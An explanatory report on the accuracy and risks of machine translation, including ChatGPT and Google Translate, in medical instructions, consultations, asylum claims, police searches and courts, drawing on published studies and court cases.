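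Whatever the language, it becomes suspicious if a reviewer makes no changes over many texts. If 2% of sentences contain a harmful error, as one test of Google Translate into Spanish found, the chance that ten 20-sentence leaflets contain none is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. The chance would be higher with newer software, or if errors cluster in a few leaflets. Working time is a cruder sign of whether a reviewer has checked the text. At the fastest pace in Brewster and colleagues' study, a 750-word consent form would take 35 minutes, so a reviewer who returns one in five minutes has probably not compared the translation with the original.

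The office can also test reviewers with a planted error, even if no one there knows the other language. For example, it can take a Somali leaflet that a trusted translator has already approved, change "twice a day" to "three times a day" only in the English text, and send both texts out for review. A reviewer who compares them will report the mismatch. The office then throws away the altered copy so that it never reaches a patient.

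Five planted errors test a reviewer better than one, which proves little. If the office accepts reviewers who find at least four of the five, someone who catches 90% of such errors passes about 92% of the time, and someone who catches half passes about 19% of the time. Planted errors are easier to find than real ones, so a pass shows that the reviewer compares the texts, but not that they would catch a subtle mistake.

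A test with planted errors can't show that a person did the review, because language models are good at finding such errors and a reviewer could paste both texts into one and return its corrections. The office can require in the contract that a named translator read both texts, then phone that translator to ask about a particular change. It can also have someone answer a few questions in English from the translated text alone, such as when the parents should bring the child back to hospital. The best person to answer them is a translator from another company, who has no reason to protect the first reviewer's work.

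An office can verify a translator's qualifications more easily than how carefully they review a text, but staff have to ask about the right qualifications. An interpreting certificate is evidence of skill in speech, and a translator may have passed an exam in translating from Spanish into English but none in the other direction. For some languages no exam exists, and the office may know of only one translator. Staff can still test that translator by planting errors in the text and asking questions in English, but they have nobody else to check the answers.

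## Medical instructions and consultations

An emergency doctor has written discharge instructions in English for a patient who reads only Vietnamese and is going home tonight. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional translation commonly takes several days, and 90 to 120 minutes at best. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received their instructions in it. The doctor could paste the instructions into an app and hand over a Vietnamese version in a minute. American rules require a qualified translator to review the translation first, but a doctor would mainly need the app when no translator is available.

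### Early tests on written instructions

Chen, Acosta and Barry (2016), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, found that Google Translate translated "Stop smoking" perfectly into Spanish and Chinese but made more mistakes as the English became harder to read. Their professional Spanish translator did not do significantly better than the software, and wrote one sentence that could have had a bad effect on patients.

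The harm rates used earlier to estimate the risk in a whole leaflet come from a 2019 test by Khoong and colleagues on emergency department instructions, which found potentially harmful errors in 2% of sentences in Spanish and 8% in Chinese. *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (Rao, McGee and Seideman, 2024) also gives that test's rates for errors of any kind, 8% in Spanish and 19% in Chinese. About one in four of the wrong Spanish sentences was potentially harmful, compared with two in five of the wrong Chinese ones.

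Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, had native speakers of seven languages judge translations of 20 common phrases. On average, 82.5% of the translations kept the overall meaning, but this varied from 94% for Spanish to 55% for Armenian, so the average was of little use to a doctor with an Armenian patient.

The type of text matters as well. Rao and colleagues describe a 2021 test of Google Translate on the advice that pharmacists give about the 100 most used drugs in the United States. It translated 76.5% of the advice correctly into Chinese, 54.1% into Arabic and only 38.2% into Spanish, which is usually its best language. The testers rated 29.1% of the mistranslations as highly significant or potentially life-threatening. A hospital that had approved the software for Spanish because it handled simple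 phrases well would have badly overestimated its accuracy on drug advice.

### Language models and real leaflets

A 2024 study by Brewster's group, which the American Academy of Pediatrics summarises, compared translations of 20 standardised instructions for the parents of sick children. ChatGPT and Google Translate made about as few clinically significant errors as professional translators in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, but both were riskier in Haitian Creole.

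In May 2023, Rao and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Google Translate on two leaflets from a children's urology clinic, totaling 132 sentences. ChatGPT made errors in 3.8% of the Spanish sentences and Google Translate in 18.1%. In Vietnamese, ChatGPT did worse, with errors in 24.2% of sentences compared with 10.6% for Google Translate. Both got more than a third of the Russian sentences wrong. Only one translator judged each language, and ChatGPT was running on GPT-3.5, an older model.

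*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency department instructions written for individual patients. Both programs translated at least 90% of the Spanish and Chinese sentences accurately. For Russian, ChatGPT-4 translated about 89% accurately and Google Translate about 80%, according to *Beyond translation* (2026), a review of AI interpreting in health care. At most 6% of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

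Wu and colleagues had a doctor write four short instructions, then translated them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese with ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Professional medical translators found potentially harmful text in the Albanian and Portuguese translations from Copilot and Google Translate. They found none in the ChatGPT-4 translations or in any of the Vietnamese ones.

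Martos and colleagues found a much worse result for Vietnamese. They took 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families and had both professionals and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator translate them into four languages. The hospital had preferred this dedicated translation program to a language model because its staff feared a language model would invent text. Other professional translators, who did not know which version was which, scored 148 sections of 30 to 80 words. The table shows how many contained a clinically significant error, meaning one that could delay or impair care or harm the patient.

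| Language | Sections with such an error, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions with at least one, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Across the four languages, the software made such an error in 48% of sections and the professionals in 13%. A hospital that saw only these combined figures might withhold the software from Spanish-speaking families, for whom it did about as well as a professional, or might not realise how bad it was in Somali.

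In Spanish, the machine and professional translations each had ten faulty sections. The machine's were in eight of the 34 instructions and the professionals' were in four, so twice as many families would have received faulty instructions from the machine. With numbers this small, the difference may be due to chance.

The professional columns also help to explain why Martos and colleagues found so many more dangerous texts than Kong and colleagues did. The scorers found a clinically significant error in 59% of professional Chinese translations, so they were strict, and many of those errors would probably never have injured anyone. The gap between the machine and professional rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone. Wu and colleagues' texts were also short, at 65 to 109 words, while the Seattle texts had a median of 243.

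Training the software on local documents did not reliably help. The Seattle hospital supplied 1,917 of its own translated leaflets in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese, and in a small trial only the Vietnamese output improved. The vendor did not offer this training for Somali. None of these studies tested a 2026 model, so the gaps between languages may be smaller now.

### What the patient would have done

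ChatGPT's Russian version of the circumcision leaflet listed warning signs that did not match the English at all. The English told parents to watch for bleeding, a fever of 101°F (about 38°C) or pus. A Russian-speaking parent whose son developed a fever would not have found it on the list and might have waited. ChatGPT also made up the last paragraph of the leaflet in both Russian and Vietnamese. The clinic could probably have caught these errors by back-translation, since invented text tends to show up when translated back into English.

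Google Translate's Vietnamese version of the same clinic's instructions told parents to "turn off" a bandage instead of taking it off. Parents would have found that odd and probably guessed the meaning. The Russian version told them to ask the front desk for an invoice instead of an account. The reviewer rated the Russian error critical, which seems harsh because the receptionist would have cleared up the mistake.

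One of Wu and colleagues' instructions was for a pregnant woman with vaginal bleeding. Google Translate rendered "dates", which presumably meant how far along the pregnancy was, as the Albanian for appointments. The patient might have worried about a check-up that nobody had booked, or tried to find out when it was. ChatGPT-4 left "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate" in the same text, so she might have thought the result described her own heart.

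Martos and colleagues list more serious errors without saying whether a person or the machine made them. One translation kept the line "Yellow Zone: I do not feel good" but dropped the instruction after it to take rescue medicine. The parent of a child with asthma would have learned which zone the child was in but not what to do.

A doctor can prevent some of these errors by rewording the English. Wu and colleagues' translators complained about "PCP" (primary care physician), which Google Translate left in English and the other two programs translated unclearly. "Your family doctor" would have been easier to translate, and "how many weeks pregnant you are" is safer than "dates". The translators also wanted medicine names left in English so that a pharmacy could identify them, but all three programs translated some. A doctor who reads no Albanian can still check that the medicine's name is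 spelled the same in the Albanian text as on the prescription.

### Consultations through a voice app

In a consultation, the app must recognise the speech, translate it and read the result aloud. *Language Translation Apps in Health Care Settings* (Panayiotou, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test in which Google Translate interpreted a simulated conversation between an anaesthetist and a Mandarin-speaking patient. It was right for 72% of the English phrases and 67% of the Mandarin ones, and did better when people spoke slowly and in short phrases.

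An app that displays a transcript of a speaker's words lets the speaker check it for mistakes. Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations*, tested this at a children's hospital in Toronto in early 2023. A professional interpreter played the parent of a feverish child with a respiratory infection, a clinician played the doctor, and Google Translate interpreted 109 paragraphs of dialogue. When speakers saw a mistake in their transcript, they repeated the paragraph up to twice.

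| Language | Wrong at first, of 109 | Noticed and corrected | Noticed, not corrected | Not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Spanish | 26 | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Arabic | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Urdu | 22 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Mandarin | 17 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

Spanish had the most errors at first, but most of them came from the app mishearing the speaker, who could see the mistake. Mandarin had fewer, but in 12 cases the app heard the words correctly and then mistranslated them, so the speaker saw nothing wrong. Doctors and patients who share no language would therefore be worse off with Mandarin than with Spanish.

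The app transcribed "little one" as "Italy won", an error any English speaker could spot on the screen. But when the French-speaking parent said that the child was very congested ("vraiment enrhumé"), the app transcribed the French correctly and then translated it as "he is really pissed off". A doctor might have found this odd for a child with a cold and asked again.

An absurd translation can reveal an error even to someone who reads only one language. An Urdu-speaking parent said that the child would normally have had two or three more diapers, and the app translated this for the doctor as "between one and 2000 diapers". Doctors ask about diapers to find out whether a child is drinking enough, and no doctor would accept that answer. But the app was also prone to confusing 4 and 10 in Mandarin, especially with a Taiwanese accent. Four days of fever and ten days are both believable, and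 a doctor would treat them differently.

The app was most accurate with formal Arabic and standard Mandarin, and less accurate with dialects. In *Understanding Acceptability of AI Triage Tools Amongst Underserved Populations* (2025), a study with Bangladeshi communities in Birmingham, a 34-year-old woman doubted that software would know the exact word she used for a symptom, and feared that the doctor would then misunderstand her.

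*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack et al., 2026) compared the app with trained interpreters on 14 passages of doctors' speech from recorded outpatient visits, with the "ums" and unfinished sentences left in. A researcher read the passages to the app, which translated them into six languages, while the interpreters worked from the recordings. Professionals translated everything back into English, and a clinician who did not know which versions came from the app judged whether the errors mattered clinically. The app made clinically significant errors in 28 of 84 cases (33.3%), and the interpreters in 4 (4.8%). The app's rate of such errors was 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese, and 42.9% in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili.

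In one case, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning". The instruction seems to have been about a daily medicine to prevent headaches, so the patient might have decided that it didn't apply to her. Feinberg and colleagues do not say whether the app or an interpreter made the mistake.

The passages averaged 78.5 words, much longer than anyone should say to an app at once, and nobody could repeat or rephrase them. This may explain part of the difference from the Toronto results. One Amharic interpreter made three of the interpreters' four clinical errors. The counts for Burmese and Swahili also look odd. The clinician reviewed only passages that the researchers had already marked as faulty, yet the table shows more clinically wrong passages than linguistically wrong ones. The overall gap is too large for these problems to explain,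 but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

Newer systems may translate consultations more accurately. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 20 real heart and lung consultations in Taiwan. Eight medical interpreters rated the accuracy of 40 exchanges on a scale from 0 to 5, and the median was 5 for GPT-4o and 2 for Google Translate. The researchers helped GPT-4o by giving it typed text and telling it who was speaking and in which clinic. The test did not measure how well GPT-4o would have recognized the speech, and no patient depended on the result.

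They also found that UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app, produced exactly the same translation as Google Translate in 87% of 2,450 exchanges. UD Talk relies mainly on Google's translation technology, so a nurse who tried both apps would learn almost nothing from their agreement.

For Spanish, an app and an interpreter may now differ more in delivery than in meaning. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared a voice app developed by the researchers' own university with certified interpreters, using scripted visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic. Bilingual clinicians rated the recordings from 1 to 5. The app scored 4.70 for keeping the meaning, against 4.82 for the interpreters, but 3.72 for fluency, against 4.86. Its speech was monotonous, with pauses in the wrong places. The test was an easy one, though, because scripts have none of the hesitations that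 caused trouble in real speech.

### When the conversation goes wrong

Hudelson and Chappuis (2024), in *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication*, studied real consultations at the Geneva University Hospitals. Fourteen doctors, nurses and other staff used Microsoft Translator in 52 consultations in 13 languages. The staff chose the consultations and avoided any where they expected strong emotions or a discussion of consent. When an interpreter was already booked, the interpreter waited outside in case the app failed.

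Staff achieved their goals in 43 of the 52 visits, but were satisfied with the communication in only 28. They thought both sides had understood each other well enough in 28 of the 34 visits in European languages, and in 6 of the 18 in other languages. Patients were happier with the communication, and 36 of the 41 who answered found it easy. But staff often forgot to ask patients, perhaps more often when a visit had gone badly.

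Hudelson watched 15 of the visits. When the app produced nonsense, the listener frowned or laughed, and the speaker usually rephrased the sentence. Sometimes the listener ignored a bad translation because the rest made sense. In two visits the staff called in an interpreter. Both patients became upset and had trouble remembering to tap the microphone before speaking. Both were also illiterate, so they could not have read the transcript to check whether the app had recognized their words correctly.

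Listeners can signal a mistranslation, for example by frowning, only if they notice that something is wrong. In Geneva, some errors arose when doctors asked questions by tone of voice alone, such as "You don't have hypertension?", which the app could translate as a statement. A patient who does have high blood pressure might correct the doctor, or might assume that the doctor knows best. Asking "Do you have high blood pressure?" avoids the problem. Hudelson and Chappuis did not measure accuracy and acknowledge that important misunderstandings may have gone unnoticed.

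A misunderstanding can also persist after the visit if it enters the medical notes. Many clinics now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write these notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) reports that in simulated English and Spanish visits, these programs copied interpreters' mistakes into the notes. The next doctor then reads the mistake as fact, in fluent English and with no sign that anyone interpreted.

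### A flawed translation or none

Refusing to use an app does not guarantee that a patient gets an interpreter. Brandenberger and colleagues cite a children's emergency department that used professional interpreters for only 15% of patients who did not speak a local language, although telephone interpreting was available around the clock.

*Beyond translation* sets out the case for imperfect help, citing a study according to which any language assistance improves patients' understanding, their satisfaction and how well they follow advice, compared with makeshift efforts. Kong and colleagues think machine translation may help in low-risk situations, with professional oversight. Some of the Geneva patients saw advantages over a human interpreter. One man said he would find it easier to discuss his prostate problems through an app, and a woman thought an app would make her sister less dependent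 on a controlling husband who translated for her.

Others would restrict the software much further. *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* (2026) accepts it, even for Spanish, only for low-risk matters when no professional is available. Rao and colleagues considered ChatGPT's Russian and Vietnamese leaflets unsafe to give to patients. Martos and colleagues oppose both accepting worse translations in less common languages and leaving those languages out. They want developers and hospitals to improve the software for those languages, and warn against assuming that families care more about speed than quality.

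The disagreement is hard to settle because the studies of written instructions compare machines with professionals or with each other. None compared patients who got a machine translation with patients who got only English, and none followed patients after they went home. *Beyond translation* reports that patients often feel reassured by even imperfect AI interpreting, while clinicians worry about errors. But reassurance is weak evidence of benefit, since a fluent mistranslation reassures people too.

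A patient who gets instructions only in English may well photograph the page and translate it with an app at home. The hospital then has not protected the patient from machine translation, and no clinician has rewritten "PCP", checked the medicine names or run a back-translation. A patient who has no smartphone or cannot read may get nothing from the page.

For Spanish, the evidence supports giving patients a checked machine translation rather than English alone, as long as the English is attached so that a bilingual relative or pharmacist can compare the two. It does not support this for languages in which the available software gets nearly every leaflet wrong. For those languages, the doctor could ask a telephone interpreter to translate the English page aloud while the patient records it on a phone. The patient could also ask the interpreter questions.

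A live consultation gives the doctor and patient some chance to catch translation errors. If a doctor uses an app to ask where it hurts, the patient can point, and an examination may expose a wrong answer. But nobody is there to correct a wrong dose once the patient is at home. An app is therefore easier to defend for taking a history while the hospital looks for an interpreter than for explaining the treatment at the end, by which time an interpreter may have arrived.

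## Asylum claims, police stops and courts

When an app mistranslates a patient's answer, the doctor may discover the error minutes later by examining the patient. Asylum officers, police and courts, however, write the translation down and come back to it months or years later, when they are usually comparing two English texts. If a woman's written statement differs from the record of her interview, the official sees a contradiction, and the obvious explanation is that she changed her story. She can't read either text, and she may learn which sentence counted against her only after she has lost.

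### The Afghan statement

In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, who translates Afghan languages, was working with a Pashto-speaking refugee whose asylum claim a US court had rejected. The woman had told interviewers that she was alone during one event, but her written application seemed to mention other people, and the judge considered this enough to refuse her claim. Mirkhail checked the documents and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we", according to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023).

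Mirkhail works with Respond Crisis Translation, a network of more than 2,500 translators who help migrants. Accounts differ on whether the language was Pashto or Dari, another major language of Afghanistan. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an unnamed translator called it a Dari translation. Pashto is better supported, because Rest of World published first and its account comes from a named translator who had seen the papers. The case also appears in Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* and in an opinion piece from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Readers who find the story in several places could easily mistake it for several cases. Rest of World does not name the woman, the court or the software, so outsiders cannot check the story against the case file.

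The best time to catch the error was before anyone filed the statement. Federal rules for US immigration courts require the translator of each document to sign a certificate that they are competent and that the translation is accurate. When someone who knows no English signs a statement in English, the courts also expect a certificate that someone read it to them in a language they understand. The woman would have noticed the error immediately if she had heard "we" in Pashto. Rest of World does not report whether anyone signed either certificate. Because software cannot sign the translator's certificate, a person has to, and a helper who reads no Pashto can do so without knowing whether the translation is accurate.

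The woman could also have put the English into an app and read the result in Pashto, if she could read. This check, called back-translation, works better for her than for most users because she knows what happened to her, and "we" would probably come back as "we". At the hearing, the judge could have asked her, through an interpreter, who was with her during the event. The judge could have asked this without suspecting the software, to understand the difference before deciding what it meant. Rest of World does not report whether the judge asked, or what happened to the claim after Mirkhail found the mistake.

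### What a contradiction proves

Officials treat contradictions as evidence because liars find it hard to repeat an invented story. Even rare translation errors weaken that evidence. Suppose an official compares two separately translated accounts on 20 points, and each translation has a 1% chance of an error on each point. An applicant who tells the same true story both times still has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, of contradicting herself at least once on paper.

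Translation errors can make a contradiction much weaker evidence that an account is false. Suppose that, with perfect translation, 60% of false accounts contain a contradiction and so do 10% of true ones, because honest people forget things. A contradiction then multiplies the odds that the account is false by 6. If translation errors add a contradiction to a third of the accounts that had none, the shares rise to about 73% and 40%, and a contradiction multiplies the odds by only about 1.8. An official who starts out undecided and finds a contradiction should then be about 65% sure that the account is false, instead of 86%.

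These numbers are illustrative, and real errors cluster in difficult passages. But an official who doesn't know how a translation was made has no reason to give it less weight, and will keep treating the contradiction as strong evidence.

Human interpreters also create contradictions, and one who says "we" for "I" does the same damage as the software did. In the American hospital recordings, even well-trained interpreters made roughly one possibly harmful error every four visits, and an asylum interview is often much longer than an emergency department visit. But the applicant has a better chance of exposing a human error, because a lawyer can ask an interpreter what they heard and why they chose a word.

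### Other errors in asylum papers

Most reports of bad translations in asylum papers come from organisations that supply human translators. Their staff see the files that went wrong, so they can reliably describe particular errors but not how often errors happen. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported in 2023 that apps had translated names as months of the year (the Spanish name Julio is also the word for July), given wrong time frames and mixed up pronouns. An official who finds a different name or date in the passport may suspect the applicant of lying.

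The table gives the errors that someone has tied to a particular applicant, and what they said came of each.

| Reported error | Who reported it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| "I" became "we" in an Afghan woman's statement | The translator who examined the papers | A judge refused the claim |
| Lawyers missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their app kept breaking down | Respond's founder, Ariel Koren | The lawyers ran out of time |
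| A survivor of domestic violence named her abuser as "mi jefe", a colloquial term for a father that literally means "my boss" | Respond | Respond intervened |

The translation "my boss" would make sense to a lawyer or official reading the English, but it would turn an account of violence at home into one about an employer, which may be a weaker claim or none. A Spanish speaker who knew the expression would have noticed the error immediately. A lawyer might also have caught it by asking an ordinary follow-up question, such as whether she lived with this man.

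Advocates also make much broader claims. Respond Crisis Translation and a partner organisation write in *Lost in AI mistranslation* that mistranslations often lead to refusals for "inconsistencies". That is plausible, but "often" is an impression. Muhammed Yaseen, a member of Respond's Afghan team, told Rest of World that he would expect at least 40% of asylum decisions to be wrong if people relied on machines for Afghan languages. This is one translator's forecast about a hypothetical, not a measured error rate. More usefully, he said the tools he had tested could not translate some Dari dialect words for relatives, or specialised words such as military ranks. A former soldier who fought alongside American forces may need his rank to show why the Taliban would look for him.

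Rest of World found it difficult to tell how common machine translation is in the US immigration system. Three large translation companies that work for federal immigration agencies advertise it among their services, but each agency decides whether to use it.

### Officers reading refugees' posts

An internal US Citizenship and Immigration Services manual gave officers guidance on reading refugees' social media posts in languages they did not know. It described free online services such as Google's as "the most efficient approach" and included step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can't Replace Human Translators* made this guidance public in 2019.

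The manual covered only refugees whose spouse or parent already had refugee status in the United States. The country admitted 1,679 of them in 2017, about 3% of all refugees it admitted that year. USCIS has said it would not refuse a refugee based on social media information alone. ProPublica did not identify anyone the agency had refused because of a mistranslated post. But advocates say refugees usually get little detail about why they were refused, so someone refused over a mistranslation might never find out.

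ProPublica asked language professors to compare Google's translations of casual posts with their own. In one Urdu post, the writer recalled many spankings and plenty of parental love. Google translated this as "The beating is too big and the love is too windy", which is odd enough that an officer would question the translation. A satirical Persian post about Iranian officials with relatives in the West asked "Whose child lives in America?" Google translated this as "When will you taste America?", which a suspicious officer might read as a threat. Microsoft's translation was "Who is the American?", so an officer who tried both services would have seen that they disagreed.

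A draft review of one of the agency's own pilot programmes had concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient", and in another pilot the agency had needed native Arabic speakers to assess two cases fully. The agency acknowledged in the manual that online translation services might fail on dialect and colloquial language, but it left each officer to decide whether to request an expert. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, pointed out that an officer who doesn't know the language is unlikely to know when a post needs an expert.

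### Asylum systems in 2025 and 2026

The US Attorney General has encouraged federal agencies to use machine translation since July 2025. But the main problem reporters and lawyers describe in immigration courts in 2026 is a lack of interpreters. L.A. TACO's *Trump’s ‘Deportation Judges’ Take Over Has Begun* (2026) describes the case of a man in a Californian detention centre. Officials held his "credible fear" interview, which screens people for a possible asylum claim, in English and marked it as failed. Guards then took him to court dozens of times, and all but once the court postponed his case because it had no interpreter.

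Truthout's *A New Practice Puts Hundreds of Immigrants Before Judges* reported that in June a Manhattan judge sent about a dozen Haitians home after they had waited nearly eight hours, because all the Haitian interpreters had dropped off their calls. In another case, lawyers said, the judge kept talking to the government's lawyer with no interpreter for a Haitian woman, then explained to her why she could not ask for asylum. Connecticut Public's *Immigration legal reps decry 'mega-master' hearings, lack of due process in court* (2026) quotes a lawyer who knew of the case.

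An app might have helped the man in detention, who had to be interviewed in a language he did not speak. But it would also have produced a fluent English transcript, which a later judge would probably give more weight than the record of an interview that had plainly failed. The Haitians in Manhattan lost a day and had to come back, but their files contained no statements they had not made.

In 2023, Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, used machine translation indirectly. To reduce a backlog of asylum claims, it sent some applicants a questionnaire instead of interviewing them with an official interpreter. They had to answer in English within 20 working days or risk refusal, so many would have had to rely on an app or a friend to translate their answers, which the Home Office kept.

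The Home Office now uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, though not to translate them. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that every asylum caseworker has had a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o since April. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but many of its figures come from the government. In the pilot, 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. After the launch, the department's experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the department checked 203 summaries and 45 of them (22%) failed.

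Applicants may correct the record of their interview, but nobody tells them about the summary or shows it to them. The caseworker could catch a bad summary by reading the transcript, which is in English. Neither the caseworker nor the experts could catch an interpreter's mistake that way, because the transcript would contain it too. Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* covers a longer study by Open Rights Group and lists other uses of AI, such as estimating applicants' ages and searching phones for evidence, but not machine translation of interviews.

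Australia's Department of Home Affairs, which handles immigration, promised in the February 2025 version of its *AI Transparency Statement* (2026) that humans would verify everything its AI systems produce. That version did not mention translation, and the department revised it in March 2026. Such a promise means little for a translation unless the person verifying it reads the other language. NAATI, the national body that accredits translators and interpreters, advises against using AI language systems in high-risk assessments without expert supervision by a certified practitioner, according to the Western Australian Office of Multicultural Interests' *Artificial Intelligence in Language Services*.

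The European Union's asylum agency has promoted automated translation for registering applicants to "shorten … face-to-face time" and cut costs, according to Verfassungsblog's *Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (2025). Registration consists largely of names, dates and places, but an official can later compare those details with the interview, and applicants can't easily explain a wrong date that they never saw.

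### Asking to search a car

On 21 September 2017, Kansas trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed his questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. Judge Carlos Murguia gave this account in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, a 2018 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas.

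Google Translate turned Wolting's question, "Can I search the car?", into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" The English verb "search" can mean to look for something or to look through it, but "buscar" means to look for it. Google Translate translated the Spanish back into English as "Can I find the car?" Wolting testified that he also pointed two fingers at his eyes and then at the car. Cruz-Zamora answered "Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes" and stood by the road while Wolting found about 14 pounds (6 kilograms) of methamphetamine and cocaine.

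American police may search a car without a warrant if the driver consents. The government has to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and that the police did not use force or pressure to get it. Murguia decided that it had not proved this, and excluded the drugs from evidence. The patrol car's camera recorded what Cruz-Zamora said, but nobody had a record of what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen. Moments before the "yes", Cruz-Zamora had told Wolting that he did not understand. A professional interpreter who reviewed the recording found that he said so nine times.

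The government argued that the evidence should be allowed anyway, because Wolting had relied on Google Translate in good faith. Courts allow this good-faith exception mainly when an officer reasonably relies on somebody else's mistake. The government pointed out that someone who speaks no Spanish cannot tell whether a translation from either software or a live interpreter is accurate. Murguia answered that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal. Wolting had also admitted that an interpreter would be more reliable.

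The government was right that Wolting could not judge either an interpreter's translation or the machine's by listening. But an interpreter could have asked Cruz-Zamora what he thought the question meant, and could have testified later about what each man said. Wolting did not know that he could call one. He could also have translated the Spanish back into English, and "Can I find the car?" is strange enough to make someone question the translation. Instead, he judged whether the answers seemed "appropriate" to his questions, although "yes" seems appropriate after almost any question.

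Police can avoid the problem by using wording that a translator has checked in advance. In a 1995 Kansas case that Murguia cited, an officer had a driver read a search request written in Spanish, and the court accepted the driver's consent. Troopers ask permission to search in much the same words every time, so a qualified translator would need to check the wording only once for thousands of stops.

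A Texas federal court had ruled the other way in May 2017, in *United States v. Salas Antuna*. A trooper looked up the phrase on Google Translate and asked "Puedo buscar" while pointing to his eyes and the car. The court acknowledged that the translation was imprecise but found his reliance on it reasonable. Murguia said the Texas case was different because the trooper there had first asked in English and the driver had opened the boot. Both rulings come from trial courts, so neither binds other judges. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (Grosdidier, 2019) calls the results of two such cases mixed. The post *"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches* on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, treats the validity of such consent as an open question that had started to come up in court.

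The burden of proof strongly affects who is harmed by a bad translation. The government had to prove that Cruz-Zamora consented, so doubt about the Spanish translation counted against the police. An asylum applicant has to prove her claim, so doubt about the translation of her statement counts against her.

### The Facebook arrest

Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning". According to ProPublica, the software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. An officer who compared the two versions would have found that they agreed, but this would not have shown that either was correct, because both came from the same system.

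ProPublica does not mention whether anyone who read Arabic checked the post before the arrest. It seems unlikely, because any Arabic reader should recognise such a common greeting. Many Israelis speak Arabic, so the police could presumably have found someone to check it within the hour. They probably did not look, because the Hebrew was clear and seemed to be about violence. The manual for American officers also relied on them to notice a bad translation, since it left them to request an expert only when it looked inadequate.

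Unlike the Afghan woman, the man could point to his own words, which were still online in Arabic. Facebook apologised for the mistake.

### Interpreters and software in court

Courts have a stronger reason than most institutions to want translation software, because they cannot find enough interpreters. Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters, according to *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026). Low pay, stress and the psychological toll of the work make it hard to recruit and keep them.

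Human interpreting in court can also go badly wrong. In a trial at the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, lawyers found more than 200 errors in the interpretation of an Arabic-speaking witness and argued that they had distorted the witness's evidence. Open Forum's *Lost in translation* (2026) reports that the trial continued only after the court had the transcripts reworked, with a second interpreter reviewing them. Sandra Hale, a researcher on legal interpreting, told Open Forum that courts and other services sometimes use untrained people, or give trained interpreters poor working conditions.

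The Victorian errors were many, but the court could repair them because lawyers on both sides had a reason to look for them, a second interpreter was available, and the trial could wait. In the Afghan woman's case, one pronoun was changed, and apparently nobody compared the two languages until Mirkhail read her papers. A court can't make every translation correct, but it can preserve what a second translator would need to check one. For speech, that means a recording of the original language as well as the English. For an app, it means the original text, the translation, the name of the program and the date, since the same program may translate the sentence differently a year later.

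The Lowy Institute's article claims that people have relied solely on machine translation in court to understand decisions that would change their lives. It names no case or country, so the claim is hard to assess. The practice would be risky even with good software. A defendant who misunderstands his sentence or an appeal deadline may have nobody to ask, and the judge can't tell from a nod whether he has understood.

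American immigration rules on documents regulate the translator, not the tool. A qualified person can correct a software draft and sign the certificate, and the court will see only the signature. That is defensible if the person has compared the translation with the original, and NAATI's advice is much the same. But if they sign without reading the original, the certificate is worse than none, because it gives the judge a reason to stop questioning the translation. A lawyer who doubts a certificate can ask the signatory, under oath, to translate a paragraph of the original aloud.

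## Public notices and emergency warnings

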